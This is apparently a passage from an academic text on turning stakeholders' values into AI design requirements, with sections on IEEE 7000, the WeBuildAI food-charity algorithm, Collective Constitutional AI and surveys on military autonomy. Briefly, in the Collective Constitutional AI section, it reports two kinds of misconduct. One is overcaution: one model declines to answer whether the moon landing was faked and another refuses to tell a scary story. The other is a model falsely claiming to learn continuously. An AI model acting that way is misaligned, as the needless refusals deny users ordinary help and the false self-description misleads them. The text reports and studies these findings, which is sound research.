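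The argument also needs to compare participation with other ways of increasing control, which none of the eight premises does. Even if participation increases control, a developer would want to know whether a well-run regulator or a strict certifier would increase it more for the same money.

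## Turning stakeholders' values into design and test requirements

Calvert's argument depends on participants' reasons changing how a system behaves, but he leaves the engineering to others. People state their values in ordinary words, which engineers must turn into requirements they can test. They cannot test a car for respect towards pedestrians, for example, but they can test whether it stops within a given distance or makes a sound of a given loudness. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) uses the title as a collective name for methods for turning values into such requirements, including value sensitive design, value-based engineering and methods devoted to a single value such as privacy.

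### Finding the people and their values

Turning values into requirements begins with listing the direct and indirect stakeholders. Van de Poel counts anyone who interacts with the technology as direct, so a pedestrian who has to deal with a driverless taxi at a crossing is a direct stakeholder even if she never rides in one. Someone whose bedroom faces the street is an indirect stakeholder and is easier to forget.

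Designers then find out which values are at stake. They can read laws and codes of conduct, study the technology's likely effects, interview people or show them prototypes. Batya Friedman and David Hendry list 17 methods for value sensitive design. Others include participatory value evaluation, a survey in which members of the public choose between designs.

Van de Poel wants designers to ask whether there are good reasons to pursue a value that stakeholders state, much as Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons would require. Some people, for example, think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that doesn't make discrimination a value to design for. Van de Poel adds that designers and their clients should not settle this question by themselves, and suggests that stakeholders deliberate about it together. Somebody can already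 drop a participant's concern at this stage, for good or bad reasons.

A ready-made list of values can also narrow what a team looks for. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes students in Vienna who assessed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had first read a list of values named privacy as the main issue, while those who went to the shop and talked to customers learned that the customers cared most about getting help on the spot and would share their location in return. This is an anecdote, and weaker evidence than the experiments others have run on eliciting values, but it is a reason for caution when a team plans to work from a checklist.

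### Value, norm, requirement

*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (van de Poel, 2013) proposes a three-level tool for engineers called the *value hierarchy*. The top level contains values, which are general statements of what is good. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to build and check. Designers can work downwards by asking what a value requires, or upwards by asking what a requirement is for. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to its value, but logic alone cannot guarantee that it is either, so each step down involves judgement.

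*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture he gave, includes his example of a housing system for hens. The value of animal welfare leads to two norms, that a hen should have enough living space and that there should be laying nests. The first norm leads to requirements of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can measure both and trace them back to animal welfare, although the minimum floor space per hen is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.

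Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed the question mattered morally but said his approach did not cover it. Designers use the hierarchy after somebody has decided what to build, so it has no obvious place for a resident who objects to having driverless taxis at all.

The institute's account also criticises the three-level diagram for leaving out a step that Van de Poel himself stressed in the lecture. Before writing norms, designers have to decide what the value means, which he calls conceptualisation. Privacy in a health app could mean secrecy, so the app should collect little data and delete it soon. If it means control, users need a way to give and withdraw consent. It could also mean that information stays in its proper setting, so that a doctor sees it and an employer doesn't. A company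 could advertise any of these apps as protecting privacy, but a patient who asked for privacy in a workshop might be unhappy with two of them.

### A worked example: the silent car

Suppose a blind woman tells a taxi company's designers that she can't hear their driverless cars coming and doesn't know what they will do. Electric cars make little noise at low speed, and regulators in Europe and the United States already require them to emit an artificial sound. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from those rules.

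When a pedestrian raises a concern about silent cars, designers should ask whether she means safety, which is the obvious value, or independence. If she means only that she doesn't want to be hit, a silent car that always brakes in time is safe, and the company need not change anything. If she wants to go out alone and judge for herself when to cross, the silent car fails however well it brakes.

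Suppose she means independence. The norm could then be that a pedestrian who relies on hearing can detect an approaching car in time to decide whether to cross. To make this measurable, engineers need some assumptions. A street 6 metres wide takes 5 seconds to cross at 1.2 metres per second, and they allow 1 second for the decision. A car at 18 km/h covers 5 metres per second, so the distance at which she must be able to hear it is

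5 × (6 ÷ 1.2 + 1) = 30 metres.

The requirement is that a car travelling at 18 km/h be audible from 30 metres away against ordinary street noise, which the engineers assumed to be 55 decibels. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second would need to hear it from 42.5 metres away. The assumed walking speed, which looks like a technical detail, therefore determines whom the requirement protects.

For the test, 20 blind volunteers stand at a kerb and press a button when they hear a car. The car approaches each of them ten times, mixed with periods when no car comes, so that pressing at random doesn't help. The car passes if the volunteers detect at least 190 of the 200 approaches with 6 seconds or more to spare. If they detect 192, the car passes, but all eight misses could belong to one man with some hearing loss, who would have detected only two of his ten. In that case, the car would fail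 if the company also required every volunteer to detect at least nine.

Only the trial with people can establish that a given loudness serves the norm, because a microphone in front of the bumper measures just the loudspeaker's output. The microphone would be cheaper and more repeatable, though, and is a sensible way to check each car that leaves the factory.

| Step | Result in the example | What can be lost | Who decides, unless the project arranges otherwise |
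|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting people | A blind woman takes part | People who already avoid the street because of traffic | The company |
| Interpreting the value | Independence | Her meaning, if the team writes down "safety" | The design team |
| Writing the norm | She can hear a car in time to decide | Her second complaint, that she doesn't know what the car will do | The design team |
| Setting the requirement | Audible from 30 metres at 18 km/h | Slower walkers and noisier streets | Engineers |
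| Testing | 190 detections out of 200 | A person who fails repeatedly while the total passes | Test engineers or a regulator |

Her second complaint needs its own norm and its own test. The norm might be that she can tell when a car has stopped for her. If the team writes only one norm, her second complaint is left out, even if nobody rejected it.

### When requirements conflict

Making the car audible from farther away also makes it louder for residents at night. Outdoors, loudness falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a car that can be heard from 30 metres instead of 15 must be about 6 decibels louder at the bumper. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such a conflict between values. Designers can put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum requirement for each, such as audibility at 30 metres for pedestrians and a noise limit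 at bedroom windows for residents. They can also specify one of the values differently, or invent something that removes the conflict, perhaps a loudspeaker that directs the sound along the road.

Designers need other methods when people disagree with each other. Value sensitive design says they should usually include features that most stakeholders want, called "value flows", and should avoid features that some strongly oppose, called "value dams". Applied mechanically, this rule would let residents who hate the sound block a feature that blind pedestrians need. Negotiation has a similar weakness. Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable. He also suggests deliberation in which stakeholders try to agree only on the requirement. A parent might support the sound to protect children and a blind pedestrian might support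 it to preserve independence, and they would not have to agree on which matters more.

Software can help find conflicts early. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write values as goals and turn them into structured social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that a program can check against each other. They demonstrated the approach on a network of wearable medical sensors. For the taxi, such a program could flag that "always emit a sound below 20 km/h" contradicts "stay silent in residential streets after 22:00", but people would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

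### Where a system ought to act

Designers have to decide where and when an automated car may drive, as well as how. Carmakers already specify an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a *moral operational design domain*, which limits the system to situations where it both can and ought to act. Their simplest example is a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used only on nails.

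Suppose the taxi's loudspeaker breaks during a trip. The sensors and brakes still work, so a purely technical domain gives no reason to stop. A moral domain might allow the taxi to continue only on roads without pedestrians, or require it to pull over and wait for repair.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set two conditions. First, the team must define the domain explicitly. It maps the objects, people and relationships in the setting, then uses earlier cases, interviews and workshops to look for the moral reasons that apply there. These reasons can conflict. In automated hiring, for example, an employer may want more applicants, while applicants want to control how they present themselves.

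Second, the team must build in ways to keep the system inside the domain. For physical limits it can use existing techniques, such as geofencing, which confines a vehicle to an area on a digital map, or aircraft software that blocks pilot commands that would take the plane outside safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and many cannot be put into numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will stay blurred, and conclude that humans must decide when the system should depart from it. Humans may also decide that nobody should use AI in a certain setting, so the process can take account of the objection about the battery cage.

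The proposal has no rule about who makes these decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list engineers, designers, operators, users and managers as examples of people who carry responsibility. A pedestrian may help draw the boundary in a workshop but have no say when the company moves it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do want developers to log every relevant human decision, so that an investigator can trace what the system did back to the people whose choices led to it. The log supports tracing and can include a value hierarchy.

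### IEEE 7000 and the Value Register

IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, has made this kind of record-keeping part of a formal procedure. IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), usually known as IEEE 7000, consists of five processes:

1. The team describes the system and the setting in which people will use it.
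2. The team and stakeholders identify values and rank them.
3. The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements", some technical and some organisational.
4. Engineers ask what could prevent each requirement from being met, and design a control against each threat.
5. Throughout, the organisation documents its decisions and communicates them.

In the second process, as Spiekermann and Winkler explain, participants answer three questions from moral philosophy: what benefits and harms would follow if people used the system widely, what it would do to the character of those affected in the long run, and which principles the team thinks too important for society to lose. A team can add a fourth question from the local culture's ethical tradition. Students who followed this process for a telemedicine start-up found 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits. The team groups the answers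 around a few core values and uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps, because participants seldom think of everything.

The record, called the Value Register, connects each core value to its requirements, threats and controls by a numbered chain. In the taxi example, the chain would run from independence to hearing a car in time, and then to the 30-metre requirement. A threat might be mud on the loudspeaker, and the control might be a microphone check before each trip that keeps the car parked if the sound is too quiet. An engineer who later wanted to remove the microphone to save money could look up why it was there.

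*Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* (Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, 2024) adapts the standard for programmers who describe each feature in a one-sentence "user story". It adds two clauses to the story, the first naming the values the feature promotes and the second naming those the team accepts it will reduce. The second clause makes it harder to hide who a feature disadvantages. For the taxi's sound, it would have to mention the residents' sleep.

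Stakeholders' representatives and executives rank the values together, which gives stakeholders some influence. But they rank the values by importance to the organisation, and the criteria include whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities and whether the priorities suit its business mission. The organisation then decides whether to invest. The register can show that the organisation gave a concern a low rank, but doesn't require it to reconsider.

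Use of the standard is also "wholly voluntary", according to its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) calls the IEEE 7000 series highly developer-centric and warns that voluntary frameworks may do less to address large-scale risks than binding law.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people close to the standard. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it, and Winkler was a member. They acknowledge one important limit, that managers at a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose were less willing to change course. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with a consultant who used the standard in workshops for an Austrian education provider that was getting an AI assistant. She reports that the workshops exposed risks early, built trust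 with the works council and secured users' acceptance. These are gains in acceptance and probably in design, but she gives no evidence that anyone could control the assistant better.

### Evaluation after release

A requirement can stop serving the value behind it even if nobody changes the requirement. Suppose the taxi company updates its software so that the cars drive at 27 km/h on the same street. They are still audible from 30 metres, as required, but the blind woman now has only 4 seconds' warning for a crossing that takes her 5. Someone has to rerun the test at the new speed, and remember that the 30 metres was meant to give her 6 seconds' warning.

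Values also change once a technology is in use. After Google released its Glass headset, people felt watched even when the device was not recording, and designers had to consider privacy of space as well as of information. Umbrello and Van de Poel, in a paper in Umbrello's *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), warn that a learning system may adapt until it no longer embodies the values designers built into it. They want design to continue for as long as the system is in use. *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems* (Metcalfe and van Diggelen, 2021) goes further and proposes putting evaluation at the centre of development and making users evaluators and designers, but it is a discussion paper and reports no trial.

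TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, has a more detailed proposal for military AI, the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*). It is a continuous cycle of developing, controlling, evaluating and adjusting a system, with four nested loops. Governance sets the principles for design, design determines what users can configure, and configuration sets the limits for operation. Experience in operation can prompt a review of any of the other three.

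A team of stakeholders, who all have a mandate to make decisions, assesses the risk of unintentional harm from a specific system in a specific setting. The team defines the goals and values, and may choose a "harm model" that expresses them as rules or mathematics for the machine. It then tests the system, for instance in simulation, and judges whether humans have meaningful control. The system may enter use only after these steps, with periodic checks afterwards.

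Elands and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional United Nations compound under attack from small drones while refugees walk towards it. The commander loses the video that shows her where the refugees are. Automatic defences are less accurate than a skilled operator, but she switches to them because their designers had built them, long before the attack, not to shoot at drones above people. This restriction protects the refugees even though she can no longer see where they are.

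Participants have more decision authority in this scheme than under IEEE 7000, but a formal body, probably the government, chooses them. The suggested members are lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers, developers and non-governmental organisations, so the refugees would at best have someone to speak for them. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should, and that the method is still being researched.

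Contestable AI starts with people who object to what a system has done. Alfrink and colleagues' list of features for it includes built-in safeguards, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, human review, and tools for outside scrutiny.

In the taxi example, if a car passes the blind woman in silence, she can't use a complaint form that asks for its number plate, so the company has to be able to find the car from the time and place. The car's log should record whether the loudspeaker was working. If the loudspeaker was broken, a reviewer can have it repaired. If it was working and she still heard nothing, the requirement may be wrong, and the reviewer needs the authority to reopen it. An organisation for blind people with access to the test results might also notice a pattern that no single complaint would reveal.

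### What lasts after the workshop

Interviews, value hierarchies and the Value Register mainly record stakeholders' views, and the company can agree with those views and still decide otherwise. Publishing the records helps people outside the company, because critics can hold it to a specific requirement such as "audible from 30 metres" much more easily than to a general statement such as "we care about pedestrians". The moral operational design domain does more because it restricts the machine itself, but the company can widen the domain again unless someone else has to consent.

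A test gives stakeholders lasting control when failing it has consequences and outsiders can have it repeated or revised. A regulator could make the six-second trial a condition of the taxi company's permit, so that the company could not drop it after a software update. Blind pedestrians would then have control through the regulator, if it had to consider their requests to change the threshold. TNO's stakeholder team would have this control directly for as long as its mandate lasted. A right to contest gives people less influence over the original design, but they can use it without being invited to take part. They usually use it only after something has gone wrong, which is a serious drawback when a car may already have hit a pedestrian who could not hear it.

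## Systems whose rules come from participants' votes

Stakeholders' concerns can get lost when engineers interpret them to write requirements. Some projects have tried to avoid this by asking participants for choices that a computer can count, so that the count determines the system's behaviour. The two best-known examples are a program for distributing donated food, published in 2019, and a language model that Anthropic trained in 2023 on principles chosen by members of the public. Both experiments used technology that is now old, but their published records show each step from a person's vote to what the system did.

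### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it food that will soon expire, its staff choose a shelter, food pantry or similar organisation for it, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Staff often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

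Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put that question to the people involved. Over a year they worked with 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one): the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers. Fifteen completed every individual session.

Each participant first looked at pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. After 40 to 50 choices, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor and produced a personal scoring formula:

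score = (weight for poverty × poverty rate) + (weight for travel time × travel time) + …

The program chose the weights that best reproduced the person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Those who completed the sessions then compared the estimated model with their own rule and decided which one would vote on their behalf. Ten chose the estimated model and five chose their own rule.

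Participants' answers depended partly on how they were asked. One employee's handwritten rule favoured poorer areas, but the model estimated from her choices gave more weight to short drives, because comparing pairs had reminded her of daily operations. She kept the estimated model because she found it more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted only 76% of his choices on new pairs, against 90% for the estimated model. He thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

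### How the count works

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. With *m* options, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the first choice, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last, which means 2, 1 and 0 points for three options. The option with the most points wins.

Suppose that the charity has a load of bread and three places to send it. A shelter is five minutes away in a fairly well-off area, a food pantry is 25 minutes away in the poorest part of the city, and a school programme is in between on both counts. Three groups rank them as follows:

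| Group | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Volunteers | Pantry | Shelter | School |

If each group has one vote, the pantry gets 4 points, the shelter 3 and the school 2, so the bread goes to the pantry. Now give the staff 46 votes out of 100, the recipient organisations 34 and the volunteers 20:

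- shelter: (46 × 2) + (34 × 0) + (20 × 1) = 112
- pantry: (46 × 0) + (34 × 2) + (20 × 2) = 108
- school: (46 × 1) + (34 × 1) + (20 × 0) = 80

The bread now goes to the shelter, although nobody has changed their ranking. If the volunteers keep their 20 votes, the shelter wins whenever the staff have more than 45.

The real participants also wanted unequal weights. Lee and colleagues report that, on average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly all put the staff first, because the staff run the operation and know most about it. Since only three employees shared the staff's votes, each employee's model counted for about five times as much as a volunteer's. A dispatcher still made the final choice from the twelve highest-ranked recipients, and could see on screen how each group had ranked them.

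### What the food algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those of the staff. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when every organisation gets the same to 100 when one gets everything, would have fallen from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

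This was a simulation, and it does not show that participation caused the improvement. The baseline was busy dispatchers who tended to pick organisations they had used recently. Choosing recipients at random distributed donations even more equally, with a Gini index of 32, but ignored need and distance. The study did not test an algorithm designed by the staff or the engineers alone, and a simple program that favoured poor areas might have done as well. One sign that the wider group mattered is that the staff's models gave most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups gave poverty, income and access to food about as much weight as those two factors.

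The staff also learned that the volunteers' priorities varied. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs equal weight. This modestly supports the premise that affected people know relevant reasons that designers miss.

All participants said that the charity's openness to several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight developed a more sympathetic view of the charity. These are gains in acceptance among volunteers. One participant came to trust the charity less because she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

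The algorithm was not yet in use when the paper appeared. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, researchers there have since worked with an international food rescue organisation on ways to extend the method to more communities.

### A constitution written by public vote

A language model can give too many different answers for people to rank them all in advance. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a list of written principles, called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI judges which one fits a principle better, and many such judgments train the model to prefer answers of that kind. Anyone who can change the principles can therefore change the training.

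In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, a website on which people vote on each other's statements. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127.

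The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

To choose among these statements, the software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even if the first group is so large that most voters agree overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. The statements excluded for lack of consensus included one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that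 it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

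### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two scored almost equally on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Raters also found one model slightly more harmless than the other, but it is unclear which, because the paper labels that score inconsistently.

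This experiment is better evidence that participants' choices changed a system than the food simulation is, because the two models differed only in their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing had been faked, for instance, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

A model can change in the expected direction without following a given principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. Some of the published answers give reason for doubt. The public constitution favoured responses that showed "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was continuously learning, whereas the other model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its training and did not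 change. The principle had changed what the public's model wrote about itself but not its ability to learn, and the answer conflicted with other principles that favoured truthfulness. The constitution also favoured the "least scary" response, and the public's model declined to tell a scary story that the other model told immediately, although people who want a chatbot not to be frightening may not object to such stories.

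A project in Montréal had a similarly mixed result with pictures of public spaces. *The urban right to AI* reports that 30 community organisations helped to produce 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which the researcher used to adjust an image generator. Residents then compared the adjusted generator with the original 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral in the other 1,100 cases, more than half of the total.

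### What the companies did next

Anthropic adopted little of the public constitution. In 2024 it added one principle to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, encouraging respect for the rights of disabled people, and credited the public experiment for it.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that OpenAI ran after pilot studies it had mentioned in February 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that this figure depends on which AI model interprets the document. The disagreements were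 mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to adopt proposals about the document's highest-ranking rules. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

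There is a reasonable case for such a review, because participants judged single answers and could not see whether a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. Veluwenkamp's distinction applies here, because what people prefer in one conversation may not be what they have most reason to want across millions. The review still makes the exercise a consultation in Arnstein's terms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That overstates the participants' role, since they supplied evidence for decisions the company made.

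In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. The new text is 84 pages long and explains the reasoning behind the values that Anthropic wishes Claude to follow (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges contributions from external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergymen.

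As far as these credits show, outsiders took part as invited reviewers, not voters, and the credits don't show what they changed. The new format, an 84-page argument, would also be harder to vote on than a short rule like "be respectful", because it has no obvious separate items that a member of the public could agree or disagree with in a few seconds. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places company-led processes on the second of four tiers of public involvement in AI, where communities have some influence but the company decides how much of their input to use.

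### Why adding up votes is hard

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a few modest demands together:

- it produces a consistent group ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- no single voter always gets their way;
- whether the group puts one option above another depends only on how the voters rank those two.

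The Borda count does not meet the last demand. With the weighted votes in the bread example, the shelter beat the pantry by 112 points to 108. If the school programme closes for the afternoon, leaving only these two options, the pantry beats the shelter by 54 to 46, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, but somebody has to decide which demand to give up, and that decision can determine who gets the bread. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and works well with imprecise estimates of people's preferences. They explained it to the participants, who generally approved, but three found it hard to think of an alternative.

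The public constitution avoided Arrow's problem because people voted on each statement separately instead of ranking them. The voters agreed on many principles that few people oppose, but popular principles can conflict, and the votes do not determine which should prevail. One principle was to choose the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another was to favour good manners in every situation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, so these harder questions were resolved during training rather than by vote.

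The result of a vote also depends on who can take part. The food project left out the people who ate the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the donations reached them, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff from the recipient organisations therefore spoke on their behalf. But clients can know that they cannot cook at home, or that a pantry's opening hours clash with their jobs, without understanding the logistics. One of the pantries served 500 people a month, and its employee had about 3 of the 100 votes. The participants set the groups' weights themselves, but only people the researchers had invited could take part.

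For the public constitution, the researchers tried to reduce spam by admitting only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Their sample matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but they could not match it for race. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both requirements had practical reasons, but they excluded some people whom the systems may affect.

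Even with a perfect sample, a small group can lose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public constitution as involving a kind of majority rule. The scoring method was meant to prevent this, but it protects only groups that the software can detect from their voting patterns. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 voters are blind and vote against a rule that the chatbot should explain things with pictures, while everyone else votes for it. If the blind voters' other votes resemble those of sighted voters, the software may place all 50 in one of two opinion groups of 500. Agreement is then 90% in that group and 100% in the other, so the rule scores 0.90 and easily passes, even though everyone it disadvantages voted against it.

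A weighted vote count could give more influence to the people most affected by a rule, as the food project's method allows. Somebody would first have to identify those people for each rule, which is difficult when a chatbot answers questions about everything.

### Control, or an influence that ends with training

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant people's reasons change. If the 1,002 Americans came to regret one of their principles, the model trained on it would keep answering as before until somebody retrained it.

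A single vote can still amount to control. A parliament may vote only once on a speed limit that governs traffic for decades, but it keeps control because the police can measure whether drivers obey the limit and parliament can change it if it works badly. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its principles, and the participants had no right to vote again. The instructions had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They did so for the experiment, but Anthropic decided how much of the result to use in its products.

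The food algorithm comes closer to giving participants lasting control, because each person's model votes on every new donation and the dispatcher can see when the groups disagree. Participants also said they felt responsible for the choices they made. However, a model represents what someone thought when they last answered questions. If a volunteer later learns that one neighbourhood has lost its only supermarket, her model will keep voting as it did before. Lee and colleagues planned to explore an open version in which people could join at any time and update their models. This kind of repeated voting would be a form of distal updating, provided the charity had to use the new models.

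Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, who argued that the communities living with an AI system should have decision rights over it, beyond a vote. In response, *Co-Producing AI* proposes a process that includes a community veto, which would let people stop a later change they had not foreseen when they voted. However, the participants were mostly professionals, and nobody tested whether a veto works.

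Systems also differ in how easily people can vote again. A volunteer at the food charity can do so by answering about 50 more questions, which takes about an hour, but a member of the public who wants to change a chatbot's principles has to wait until the company decides to ask again. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) think participation has the most effect on systems adapted for a particular community, because no community can afford to train a large general-purpose model.

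## Surveys that ask the public to choose a design

The food charity's participants could vote on its algorithm because researchers worked with them for a year. A survey can reach thousands of people who would never join such a project. But most surveys ask about one quality at a time, so a respondent can want a weapon to be cheap, reliable and under constant human supervision, even though an engineer with a limited budget may not be able to build it. Some researchers have therefore given the public a limited budget and asked them to choose a design as an engineer would.

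### Choosing under a budget

*Participatory value evaluation* is a survey method in which respondents see the advantages and disadvantages of each option on a list, choose within a limit that keeps them from picking every option, and then explain their choices in writing. Researchers first developed it to judge government policies. TU Delft, where some of them work, compares it to putting citizens in the government's seat. The Dutch government has used it for COVID-19 measures and flood protection.

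The budget is meant to reduce hypothetical bias, people's tendency to overstate how much they care about a value when they give up nothing to support it. But it also makes their answers depend on how many points each feature requires. Suppose a respondent has 100 points to spend on a drone. Human approval of each strike requires 80 points, while extra batteries and a video camera require 50 each. She may consider human approval the most valuable of the three and still choose the batteries and the camera, because she values the pair more. If approval also required 50, she would choose it along with one of the others. Her choice shows which package she prefers given those point requirements, but not how she ranks the values behind it.

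### A submarine and a drone

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) used this method with 1,980 Australians, asking them to improve two military systems, a mine-clearing submarine and a bomb-dropping drone. They recruited respondents from an online panel between March and May 2023 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education.

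The survey's respondents chose among options that other people had drawn up. *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes seven interviews followed by a two-hour online session with 17 people, including engineers, lawyers, ethicists and former members of the military. Participants used the names of fruits and animals so that rank and personality would matter less. They listed threats to Australia, suggested autonomous systems that could counter them, and discussed which values each system should respect. They were very worried about climate change, and one of their suggestions was a drone that plants trees. The researchers chose the submarine and the bomber for the survey because one is defensive and the other offensive. They took some design features from the session, wrote others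 themselves, and asked experts to check the costs.

This process left out two groups that the researchers had identified as stakeholders. The university's ethics rules excluded serving members of the defence force. Citizens of hostile nations might be the most likely to encounter such a drone, but the survey was open only to Australian residents, so respondents who worried about bombing innocent people were speaking on others' behalf.

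### What respondents chose

The submarine's basic design allowed it to detonate a mine without asking anyone if it was 99% sure that it had found one. Respondents could move four sliders to add human control, sensors, batteries, or parts made in Australia and allied countries. The budget covered about a quarter of all the options. For human control, they chose as follows:

| Setting | Share of respondents |
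|---|---|
| Leave the submarine fully autonomous | 31% |
| Require permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| Always require permission | 6% |
| Require permission and monitor it every hour | 1% |

Ninety-two percent of respondents were willing to let the submarine blow up a mine without permission when its confidence was high enough. Respondents increased human control less often than any other value. By comparison, 22% added no sensors and 24% did not raise the share of Australian and allied parts.

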